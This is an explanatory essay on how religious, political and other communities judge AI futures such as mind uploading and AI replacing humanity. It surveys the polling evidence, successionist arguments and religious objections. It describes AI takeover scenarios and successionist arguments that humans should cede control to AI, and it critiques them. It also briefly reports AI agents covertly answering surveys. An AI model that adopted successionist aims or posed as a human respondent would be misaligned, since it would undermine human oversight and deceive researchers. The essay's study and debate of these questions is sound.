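# Do different communities see the same AI futures as catastrophe or success?

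## The futures in question and how a verdict on them is measured

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort the future into good and bad outcomes. But people who picture the same events sometimes disagree about whether they would be humanity's greatest success or its end. The best-known cases involve human minds moving into computers and AI systems replacing humans as the leading form of intelligence. Surveys can partly answer whether religious, political, professional and national communities judge such futures differently, but the results depend heavily on what pollsters ask and whom they ask.

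One such future, set in 2200, came about without anyone being forced into anything. Most people have uploaded, which means they copied their minds into computers and gave up their bodies. AI runs the economy and makes most of the decisions that companies and governments once made. A few million biological humans remain, healthy and well fed.

Suppose Anna and Ben accept all of this, including that the uploads have real experiences and are as happy as they report. Anna thinks this future is the best thing that ever happened, since people have stopped dying. Ben thinks humanity has nearly ended, because hardly anyone is born or raises a child in the old sense, and human decisions no longer matter much. More information about 2200 would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

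*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll that gave Americans a milder version of this choice. 64% agreed that AI, by replacing people in most tasks, will undermine our sense of purpose. The other 36% preferred the statement that AI, by freeing people from most routine tasks, will let them find greater purpose. Both groups accept that AI takes over a lot of work. But the poll is an imperfect test of how people judge the same future, because "replacing" sounds negative and "freeing" sounds positive, only the second statement is limited to routine tasks, and both statements are partly predictions about how people will feel. The published results also describe the respondents both as US adults and as US adult users of AI chatbots, so it is not entirely clear whom the 64% represents.

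### Terms

The world of 2200 is assumed to have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many writers also assume superintelligence, a general intelligence far above human level.

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities above the normal range. A memory implant is enhancement in a healthy student but treatment in a dementia patient. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or is supposed to have, experiences. A successful upload would be a digital mind, and so would an AI system that has experiences but never had a human body.

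Human obsolescence means that AI does nearly all the work that economies and governments once depended on people to do. It differs from human disempowerment, a lasting state in which humans survive but no longer have meaningful control over the future. Obsolete people could in principle still own the machines and vote on what the machines do. Human extinction is the death or disappearance of all humans, and people dispute whether uploads or descendants count as human. If they do not, only a few million humans are left in the world of 2200.

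An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Value specification is the task of deciding and stating which values an AI system should act on. Anna and Ben's disagreement matters for this task because a powerful AI system that acted on Anna's values might steer towards a world that Ben regards as the end of humanity.

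### Tegmark's catalogue of futures

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected 12 "AI aftermath scenarios" in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He conceded, in a passage that the review blog Reading the Markets (2017) quotes, that "there's absolutely no consensus on which, if any, of these scenarios are desirable". Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, condensed each of the 12 into a sentence or two for the institute. Six of them divide people especially well:

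- *Libertarian Utopia.* Humans, cyborgs (part human, part machine), uploads and superintelligences live together in peace because all of them respect property rights.
- *Benevolent Dictator.* An AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people think it a good thing.
- *Protector God.* A nearly all-powerful AI maximizes human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists.
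- *Enslaved God.* Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth and technology, for good or ill depending on who controls it.
- *Descendants.* AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and humans come to see the AIs as worthy children who will accomplish what their parents could only dream of.
- *Reversion.* Humanity prevents superintelligence by going back to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish.

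People disagree about these futures for different reasons. For Protector God, they disagree about whether feeling in control is enough or whether people need actual control. Enslaved God looks like prudent engineering to someone who thinks AI systems feel nothing, and like slavery to someone who thinks they have feelings. Some people would see Reversion as a rescue, while others would see it as a permanent loss of nearly everything humanity could have become, even though it kills nobody.

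Descendants is the hardest case, and comparing it with Conquerors, another entry in the catalogue, helps show why. In Conquerors, an AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them. Both stories end with AIs in charge and no humans, but they differ in how the humans disappeared and how they felt about it. A person who cares only about whether humanity continues should condemn both. The wording of Conn's summaries is also already partly a verdict, so a pollster who read out "graceful exit" and "worthy descendants" would measure the reaction to those phrases as well as to the future they describe.

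Tegmark turned the catalogue into a public questionnaire, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. He asked them whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilization should strive for, and which of the 12 scenarios they preferred. These questions are close to ideal for finding out how people judge AI futures, but the institute published the answers as charts, and the accompanying text does not break them down by religion, politics, profession or country.

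Without that breakdown, the survey cannot show whether communities differ. People also chose to take part, and the questionnaire accompanied a book about superintelligence, so many respondents probably had a strong prior interest in the subject. Such self-selection can distort the results. Suppose 20% of the population would welcome the Descendants future, and these people are three times as likely as everyone else to fill in the questionnaire. They would then make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, of respondents. Adding respondents would not correct this overestimate of about 23 percentage points. It would only reduce the random error, which is already under one point with 14,866 people.

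### Who answers

Survey researchers try to avoid this with a probability sample, in which they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. Opt-in samples are cheaper and recruit volunteers through channels like advertisements and reward websites. Opt-in firms usually set quotas for traits such as age and sex, and weight the answers to match the population. This makes their samples better than those from an open web form, but it cannot correct for traits nobody measured.

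Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in and three probability-based samples, each of about 5,000 US adults in 2021, against 28 figures from government data. The probability-based samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The errors for subgroups are more worrying for a comparison of communities. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, while the probability-based samples were off by 3.6 for both groups. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through for the reward and tend to answer yes to everything.

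Such people can make groups appear to differ when they don't. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) repeated the question word for word with a probability sample, the figure was 3%, the same as in every other age group. This error most affects estimates of views that few people hold, and approval of human replacement may well be one of those views.

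Screening out bogus respondents helps only somewhat. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tried three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents and found that none reliably solves the problem. Matching people to voter records made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents. AI agents have begun to fill in surveys too. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran detection tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The suspect respondents also rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the others did (2.47 against 1.04 on average), so their answers could bias a survey about AI in AI's favour. Some researchers use a language model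 to simulate respondents instead of surveying people. This is a poor way to compare communities, because simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, as Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

Even a good sample can be too small to show how small communities differ. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a probability panel of 1,320 US adults and splits the answers by party, age and AI use. For a share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which is under 3 points for the whole panel. A religious minority that makes up 5% of the panel would contribute 66 people, with a margin of 12 points before any adjustment for weighting. Only a very large gap between that group and other groups would be detectable.

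Often nobody has collected a breakdown by community. Whether people think AI systems could be conscious matters a great deal for how they judge a world of digital minds, but *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) noted that all public polls on the question came from the United States and the United Kingdom. It called for future polls to record religion and political orientation.

### Forecast, worry and verdict

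A verdict on a future is a judgment of whether it would be good or bad. Polls about AI mostly measure whether people expect a future or worry about it, which are separate questions.

Forecasts are the easiest measure to recognise. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, Americans who expected AI to become sentient gave a median estimate of five years, which doesn't measure whether they would be pleased. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

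Worry is harder to interpret because it mixes how probable an outcome seems with how bad it seems. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival, nearly three times the share that called extinction likely in The Argument's poll. The polls covered different populations at different times, but such a wide gap is unsurprising, since a person can reasonably worry about something unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges this problem in its own data, in which 1,345 researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. Their answers don't show whether a scenario caused concern because it seemed disastrous or because it seemed likely. Low worry is even harder to interpret, because someone who thinks AI will never replace humanity and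 someone who looks forward to it may both tick "not concerned".

Some survey questions define an outcome as bad before asking about it. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from a survey of US adults by a research centre on AI governance, defines a "global risk" as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents can then judge how probable such an event is, but not whether it is bad. Other questions combine outcomes that respondents might judge differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of a question in which the group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them answered 5% or more, but a researcher who dreads extinction and would be content under a Benevolent Dictator could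 not express this difference.

People can support the same AI policy but hold different views of the future it concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 US adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or ever. Those who said "never" may be rejecting the future itself, while those who said "not until it is safe" may be keen on it and just want developers to be careful.

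To measure a verdict on a future, a pollster has to specify the facts of that future and then ask people to judge it. The polling firm Blue Rose Research has come fairly close to this. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success; 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 65% rejected a world without work. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (Ramamurti) describes another Blue Rose survey, in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups most favorable to the idea, fewer than 30% thought it a good thing to be free to pursue their own interests instead. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that an earlier Blue Rose report on AI ended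 by identifying which messages increase support for Democrats. That doesn't make the newer numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check the wording of the questions carefully. Pollsters also can't stop respondents from adding facts of their own; for example, a person who hears "a world without work" may picture a world without wages.

### Why groups differ

Even if a survey with a sound sample and a clear verdict question found that regular churchgoers condemn uploading more often than other people, that correlation would not show that religion was the cause. Churchgoers may also be older or less familiar with computing, and either could produce the gap. Researchers can adjust statistically for the traits they measured, but not for the rest, and they cannot randomly assign people a religion.

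In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short scenario and compare their judgments. Half might read that the biological body dies during uploading, and half that it lives on beside the copy. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in condemnation beyond what chance would produce must come from the death of the body. Researchers can also check whether that detail affects religious readers' judgments more than other readers'. This would be a clue to what the two groups care about, but it wouldn't prove that religion is the cause.

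The more checks like this a study runs, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* describes an experiment that randomly showed respondents one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which applications use it. With ten applications each tested at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The researchers therefore lowered the threshold to 0.5% per test. Splitting a survey by religion, party, profession and country, then reporting the most striking gap, carries the same risk.

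## The case for counting merger, uploading or replacement as success

People who welcome a future of uploads or AI successors do so for different reasons, which critics often fail to distinguish. The Compact magazine essay *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* attributes "the ideology of technological succession, or transhumanism" to AI entrepreneurs, equating the two. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, objects to a related confusion, a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism.

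Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Successionism is the view that it could be good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. A transhumanist may hope to live for a thousand years, while a successionist can be content with a future in which they are dead and have no living human descendants. Anna welcomed the world of 2200 because people had stopped dying, which is a transhumanist's reason. She could consistently call the same world a catastrophe if the humans had died out and its computers held only AI systems.

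### Becoming posthuman

In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defended the transhumanist hope by arguing that some posthuman ways of living would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. The second claim is about benefit to the people who become posthuman. A galaxy full of blissful strangers might be wonderful, but it would not benefit Bostrom himself, and neither would an upload that merely resembled him. Transhumanists who favour uploading as a way to escape death therefore have to believe that a person can survive it.

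Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, describes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* what people would gain: freedom from disease, ageing and inevitable death, much greater physical and mental abilities, and emotions adjusted to each individual's preference. It also grants that the result could no longer accurately be called human. So a transhumanist can accept a future without humans, provided people chose to become something else.

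Some transhumanists are religious. Most members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an independent nonprofit founded in 2006, have a Mormon background. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has no official position on transhumanism. The association's *Frequently Asked Questions* starts from theosis, the teaching that human beings are God's children and can grow into godhood, and treats technology as one of the means. Many religious critics call enhancement "playing God". The association replies that the real hubris is to think we are already the end of God's creation.

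Consent matters a great deal in this version too. In the *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation*, the Mormon Transhumanist Association seeks the exaltation of individuals and communities "according to their wills, desires, and laws, to the extent they are not oppressive". The association also wants enhancement to reach as many people as possible, and it expects falling costs to help, as they did with mobile phones and genome sequencing. Its New God Argument, a case for faith based on humanity's future, assumes that humanity will not go extinct before evolving into something superhuman, so an AI that simply outlived us would not fulfil the association's hope.

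### From "mind children" to "worthy successors"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism much of its vocabulary. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity is usurped by its "artificial progeny", which he insisted was "not oblivion". In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on the reader's point of view. Both descriptions refer to the same machines, so it is understandable that readers confuse replacement with self-transformation. In a 1995 Wired interview (archived by Elon University), he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

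His 1993 scenario is gentler than the word "usurped" suggests. Robots do all the work, and taxes on robot companies pay every human a pension. Humans keep the vote, which robots never get because their makers design them to enjoy serving. People may improve their biology within broad human bounds, but anyone who wants to become a superhuman machine must leave Earth and give up legal standing as a human, including the pension and the vote. They receive enough money in return to set up a homestead in space, where superintelligence can grow without limits.

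Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), would probably dislike Moravec's contented servants. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a 2023 conference in Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He suggested that some of them might be more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

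In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no unified point of view, and nobody is in a position to impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

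Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. This is a forecast, and he gives separate reasons for welcoming the outcome. He regards understanding intelligence as a great success for science and the humanities. He also thinks the universe is moving from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, a report of a talk in Singapore, quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", but he acknowledged to Patel that succession could also turn out badly.

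Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, revived the phrase "worthy successor" and organises symposia under that name. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk he gave at one of them, in which he called consciousness perhaps the most precious thing in the universe and compared it to a flame, with humanity as a torch that happens to carry it. He asked: if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, shouldn't we let it?

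### The argument step by step

These writers differ, and none of them gives the whole case in exactly this form, but the successionist argument runs roughly as follows:

- Value lies in minds and what they experience or achieve, whatever species they belong to.
- Artificial minds could have much more of what matters than human minds do.
- Favouring humans just because they are human is a prejudice.
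- Every species gives way to others in the end, so humans cannot expect to lead forever.
- Therefore a future in which AI takes humanity's place could be better than one in which humans keep it, and people should not try to prevent it.

Transhumanists can agree that value lies in minds, since they want to leave much of human biology behind. They can also agree that artificial minds might have richer lives, because a successful upload would be an artificial mind. They only partly agree that favoring humans is a prejudice. They see no special merit in human DNA, but they need not think it prejudiced to care about their own survival or about the people now alive. They reject the idea that humans have to give way, because humans could become the more capable beings themselves. Sutton's forecast allows for this by including augmented humans among the possible successors.

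The claim that every species gives way does little to support the conclusion anyway. Everybody dies eventually, but that doesn't make it good to die at 30. Many species have died out without leaving descendants, so the history of life is a poor guide to whether something valuable will follow us. It is also doubtful that succession by AI is inevitable. According to Rifat, Sutton and the other Toronto speakers agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that culture and individual decisions can therefore matter. If so, people might decide not to build a successor, or to build it much later.

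Even if artificial minds could have far better lives than ours, that would be a reason to create them, but not obviously a reason for humans to disappear. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans kept one, the AIs would give up at most one part in 100 billion. Moravec's 1993 scenario is close to this, with Earth for the humans and space for everyone else.

A successionist could answer that humans who stayed in charge would restrict AIs everywhere. That is a fair point, but it supports humans giving up control of AIs rather than dying out, and only if the AIs would use their power well.

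### A successor without experiences

If AI systems feel nothing, a universe full of them might contain no happiness, love or curiosity, however clever they were. Faggella can accept this objection in principle. He wants consciousness to continue, so an AI without experiences would not be a worthy successor by his own standard. The problem for him is how anyone could be confident enough that an AI is conscious to hand over the world to it.

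Some successionists would reply that the potential gain justifies the gamble. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and a successor future is worth 1,000 if the successors have experiences and nothing if they don't. If there is a 5% chance that they have experiences, the expected value of replacement is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, far more than the human future's 1.

But humanity could wait and find out. If the future lasts a million years and a thousand years of research would settle whether AIs have experiences, waiting gives up only 0.1% of the future. It also keeps the human future in the 95% of cases in which the successors would have felt nothing. Waiting has an expected value of about 50.9, slightly better than replacing humanity at once. The advantage is small and depends on the made-up numbers. If the successor future were worth more than about 19,000 human ones, replacing humanity immediately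 would have the higher expected value. The disagreement would then rest almost entirely on a guess about how good alien lives could be, which seems a weak basis for an irreversible step.

Other defences of succession don't mention experience. At one of Faggella's symposia, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that it would be fine if humans did not survive, because AI systems have learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library in an empty world would also preserve human text, and few people would call that a success. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, trusts in a universal drive towards more intelligent systems. Someone who values intelligence for its own sake can reply that a library isn't intelligent, but has to accept that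 a world without any feeling could be a great success.

### Better by whose standard?

Samuel asks to whom the successors would be more valuable. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, as Sutton does when he asks people to step outside the human point of view. But it does not settle the matter in humanity's favour, because if AIs had experiences, they would be valuable to themselves too, and there might be far more of them.

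A bigger problem for successionists is choosing a standard for judging the successors. They could use things that humans already value, like happiness, understanding and kindness. But then somebody has to make sure that the successors have these things, which is a large part of what researchers mean by aligning AI with human values, and Samuel reports that successionists consider such alignment wrong. Alternatively, they could let the successors set the standard, but then almost any successor would pass. Even an AI that cared only about counting grains of sand would be a success by its own standard.

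In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) avoids the problem by assuming that the machines will share our goals and values. Sutton does not want to assume this, and he told the Toronto audience that it is arrogant to presume human goals are the best. When Patel suggested giving AI systems robust values, as parents do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but replied that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

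Faggella's appeal to value that we could never dream of is even harder to assess. His defenders might point out that an adult's life is good even though young children cannot appreciate most of what makes it so. But children grow up and can eventually confirm this. The comparison therefore supports enhancement, where the same person experiences life before and after the change, much better than it supports replacement.

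Transhumanists face part of this problem too. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is better than present humanity, and finds several faults in Bostrom's defence of this claim. Enhancement might also change a person's values, so that they approve of a change they would originally have hated. But voluntary enhancement lets unconvinced individuals decline, which the replacement of humanity would not.

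### Consent

Almost nobody has agreed to be replaced, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. This fits badly with his forecast that succession will happen whatever people want, since people could then choose how to feel about it but could not refuse it. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he also traces both AI and human flourishing to "decentralized cooperation". Cooperation requires at least two parties, so this ideal suits a world shared by humans and AIs better than one without humans.

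When Patel pressed Sutton about handing so much power so quickly to entities that people don't fully understand, Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. That is true, but it is hardly a reason to give up the influence they still have. Sutton also said that people who think the world is in a bad state, as he does, will be more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning.

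The objection has limits, though. Suppose the humans in Tegmark's Descendants scenario died out because each couple freely chose not to have biological children. Nobody would have been wronged without their consent. Anyone who still condemns that future must think something is lost when humanity ends, even if everyone got what they chose.

Voluntary enhancement can also put pressure on people who don't want it. Someone who refuses an implant may be unable to compete with colleagues who accepted one. Moravec recognised a more violent version of this problem, and wanted to send transformed humans into space because they might trample the planet.

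### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Vox reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Animal advocates use the word by analogy with racism, and the analogy is somewhat persuasive. If an AI system could suffer as much as a person, it would be hard to justify giving its suffering less weight just because it runs on silicon.

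But a person can give an AI's suffering full weight and still object to being replaced. If a happier family could make better use of your house, you could agree that they matter as much as you do and still refuse to move out. Most people also think that parents may put their own children first, within limits, and that doing so isn't prejudice against other children. Humans might be similarly entitled to favor humanity.

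Successionists can reply that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind, so a defender of partiality needs to say what it allows. It seems to justify keeping one's life, one's home and some say over the future, but not enslaving other minds for one's own comfort. Moravec's claim that robots would enjoy their bondage will not reassure everyone. The family in the house may also be within its rights to stay even if its leaving would increase the total happiness in the world. Partiality can therefore justify resisting replacement even if replacement would not be a worse outcome.

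Sutton instead asks people not to feel entitled to a future that always suits them just because they were here first. But he also says that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us. If this is a choice, he has given no reason to think that those who choose horror are mistaken. Kinship also does little to show that we should welcome our successors. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

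### The "Worthy Successor" symposia

Faggella held a symposium in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which draws on a report in Wired, he said the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He told Wired that people at the big labs know human-level AI is likely to end humanity but can't talk about it because of their incentives. Both claims come from Faggella rather than from the guests or lab employees he describes.

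Samuel attended the next event that the press covered, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It was invitation-only, and she had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Some guests wanted to keep a version of humanity going through life extension and uploading, while others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through.

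Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view", but her evidence is mostly about who attended the event, and people attend for reasons other than agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that even Faggella thinks successionism is rare elsewhere.

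Other coverage has similar limits. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about the AI industry's "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore describes some industry figures as fairly comfortable with humanity's replacement, which is a weaker claim than the headline's "secretly hoping".

These accounts show that some people at AI companies hold successionist views, but it would take a survey of the companies' staff to find out how common those views are. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism appeals to people who build AI because it resolves the tension between their work and their fear of its results. It describes successionism as less common than other ways of resolving that tension, such as the belief that it is better if the good guys build AI first. The wish to resolve the tension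 may explain why some people hold successionist views, but it has no bearing on whether those views are right.

A rare view could still have a large effect if the people building the most advanced AI held it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a 2026 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, notes that so few people have the technical ability to do this work that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for all of civilisation. Sun finds it troubling that prominent voices in AI cannot even agree that humans should stay in control.

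## The case for counting the same futures as catastrophe

Opponents of uploading and AI successors are as varied as the supporters, and few of their arguments count equally against enhancement, uploading and replacement by AI. For example, someone who thinks parents shouldn't design their children may not object to adults uploading themselves. Someone who thinks the body is part of the person will object strongly to uploading but may accept a good deal of enhancement.

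### Catholic teaching on body and soul

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, compares humanity's choice to two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people build a tower towards heaven to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered and unable to understand one another. In Jerusalem, families rebuild the ruined walls together, each responsible for its own section. Leo objects to Babel's pride, its uniformity and its readiness to sacrifice human dignity for efficiency, but he doesn't think technology is hostile to humanity in itself. He also leaves room for the hope of becoming more than human, but finds its authentic form in God's grace.

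The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, sets out the premises behind this view more clearly in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Leo's approval. It holds that God created human beings in his image, so human dignity is a gift that nobody has to earn. In its view, each person has an immortal soul that organises matter into a living body. The body is therefore part of who someone is, and anyone who thinks of it as a possession to remodel at will misunderstands what they are. Humans are also finite, and the fulfilment they hope for beyond death is a resurrection of the body that only God can give.

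If these premises are true, people do not survive uploading. Suppose a scanner records every memory in Anna's brain and her body dies in the process. The recording lacks the soul that made her body a living human being, so Anna is dead and the program is not her. A Catholic who reasons this way would conclude that most of humanity had died by 2200, even if the uploads say they are happy. Anna and the Catholic disagree partly about facts, since Anna thinks that people survive uploading.

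The commission is much more open to enhancement. It welcomes what biotechnology has done for health, and asks how far people may go in improving their abilities while keeping the good of the human being as the goal. It objects to contempt for the human condition as it is, and to a perfectionism that could split humanity into an enhanced elite and a primitive remainder on its way to extinction. Its test, whether an improvement is "authentically human", is rather vague. A memory implant that helped a teacher remember every pupil might pass, but it is hard to tell from the test alone.

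The commission would clearly reject a future in which humans are replaced, since it rules out "any form of substitution or suppression of the human" as an answer to human limits. It also endorses the philosopher Hans Jonas's maxim that people should act so that authentically human life on Earth can continue. Jonas offered this principle to believers and unbelievers alike.

Whether machines can have experiences also matters. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address to AI scientists on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools and not persons, and repeated the encyclical's claim that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He doesn't argue for this claim in the address, but if it is true, AI successors could not have the rich inner life that successionists hope for. He objects to giving AI systems rights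 or legal personhood on more practical grounds, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm confronting "a faceless entity". This concern would apply even if some machines did have feelings.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, fully endorsed the address's five central points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). None of the five mentions God or the soul, so people with no religious belief can accept them all. But they concern issues such as human oversight, autonomous weapons, fair access and international institutions, so two people could agree on every point and still disagree about a world in which everyone had freely uploaded.

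### Protestants on worth and ability

In June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The delegates expected AI to surpass human ability in particular ways, but did not think this would make humans matter less. They resolved that human worth comes from bearing God's image and does not depend on what people do or contribute.

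This conflicts with the successionist premise that value lies in what minds experience or achieve. If God grants the status, a machine cannot gain it by becoming more intelligent. The argument will not persuade people who don't believe in God, though many of them share part of the intuition. Most people think a baby with a severe intellectual disability matters as much as a Nobel laureate, which is hard to explain if worth depends on ability. But the argument doesn't settle what humans would owe to a machine that could suffer, since most Christians think it is wrong to torture a dog even though they don't believe animals bear God's image.

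The Baptist delegates also confessed that God alone can create life, that God will bring the world to its end in his own time, and that no technology can usurp his power. On a strict reading, this rules out the final catastrophe that worries many AI researchers, because AI could not end human history against God's will. AI could still degrade people, which the resolution warns about. Other evangelicals are less sure. In 2024 the Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network, issued *The Seoul Statement*, which asks whether AI will become an existential threat to humanity. It expresses concern about technologies built on the idea that human nature should never limit human freedom. Yet it calls the potential of genetic therapies immense, and it leaves open how much of our humanity depends on our genes.

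Some theologians would rather work with transhumanists than condemn them. *Anticipating a Transhumanism of Liberation* proposes a conversation between transhumanism and minjung theology, a Korean tradition centred on people who have suffered long oppression. Its main concern is the suffering of people on the margins of a technological society. An implant could do well by that standard if it were cheap and helped poor labourers, but an expensive one for executives would do badly.

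### Where the religions part ways

A Jewish story about an artificial man fits poorly with the Baptist view of creation. In the Babylonian Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Ashkenazi ruled that such a being could not count towards the ten men required for communal prayer, partly because Zeira would have had a reason to keep it if it could. So a person can believe that humans can make something like a man and still deny that it belongs to the community. By that ruling, a world that contained only artificial men could never hold a communal prayer. Zeira's test would not be much use now, since AI systems answer fluently.

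In the Qur'an, Satan vows to make people alter what God has created. Many Muslim scholars cite this verse against cosmetic changes to a healthy body but permit treatment, so they draw the moral line close to the usual one between therapy and enhancement. The Qur'an also says that every soul will taste death. In a saying collected by Abu Dawud, Muhammad urges people to seek medical treatment because God has provided a remedy for every disease except old age. A Muslim could reasonably take this saying as encouragement for medicine and a warning against trying to abolish ageing.

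In the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, Krishna compares the self moving from one body to another to a person changing worn-out clothes. A Hindu who accepts this has little reason to share the Catholic objection that uploading leaves out an essential part of the person. But accepting it doesn't mean endorsing uploading. In Hindu teaching, karma rather than scanning determines where the self goes next, and many Hindus seek to be free of rebirth altogether.

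Buddhists generally deny that there is a permanent self. In conversations with scientists, published in 1992 as *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer. Yet early Buddhist texts list the craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering. On this view, even a million happy years as an upload might prolong that craving and the suffering it causes.

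These readings of texts are a poor basis for predicting how members of each religion would answer a survey, because believers often depart from their texts.

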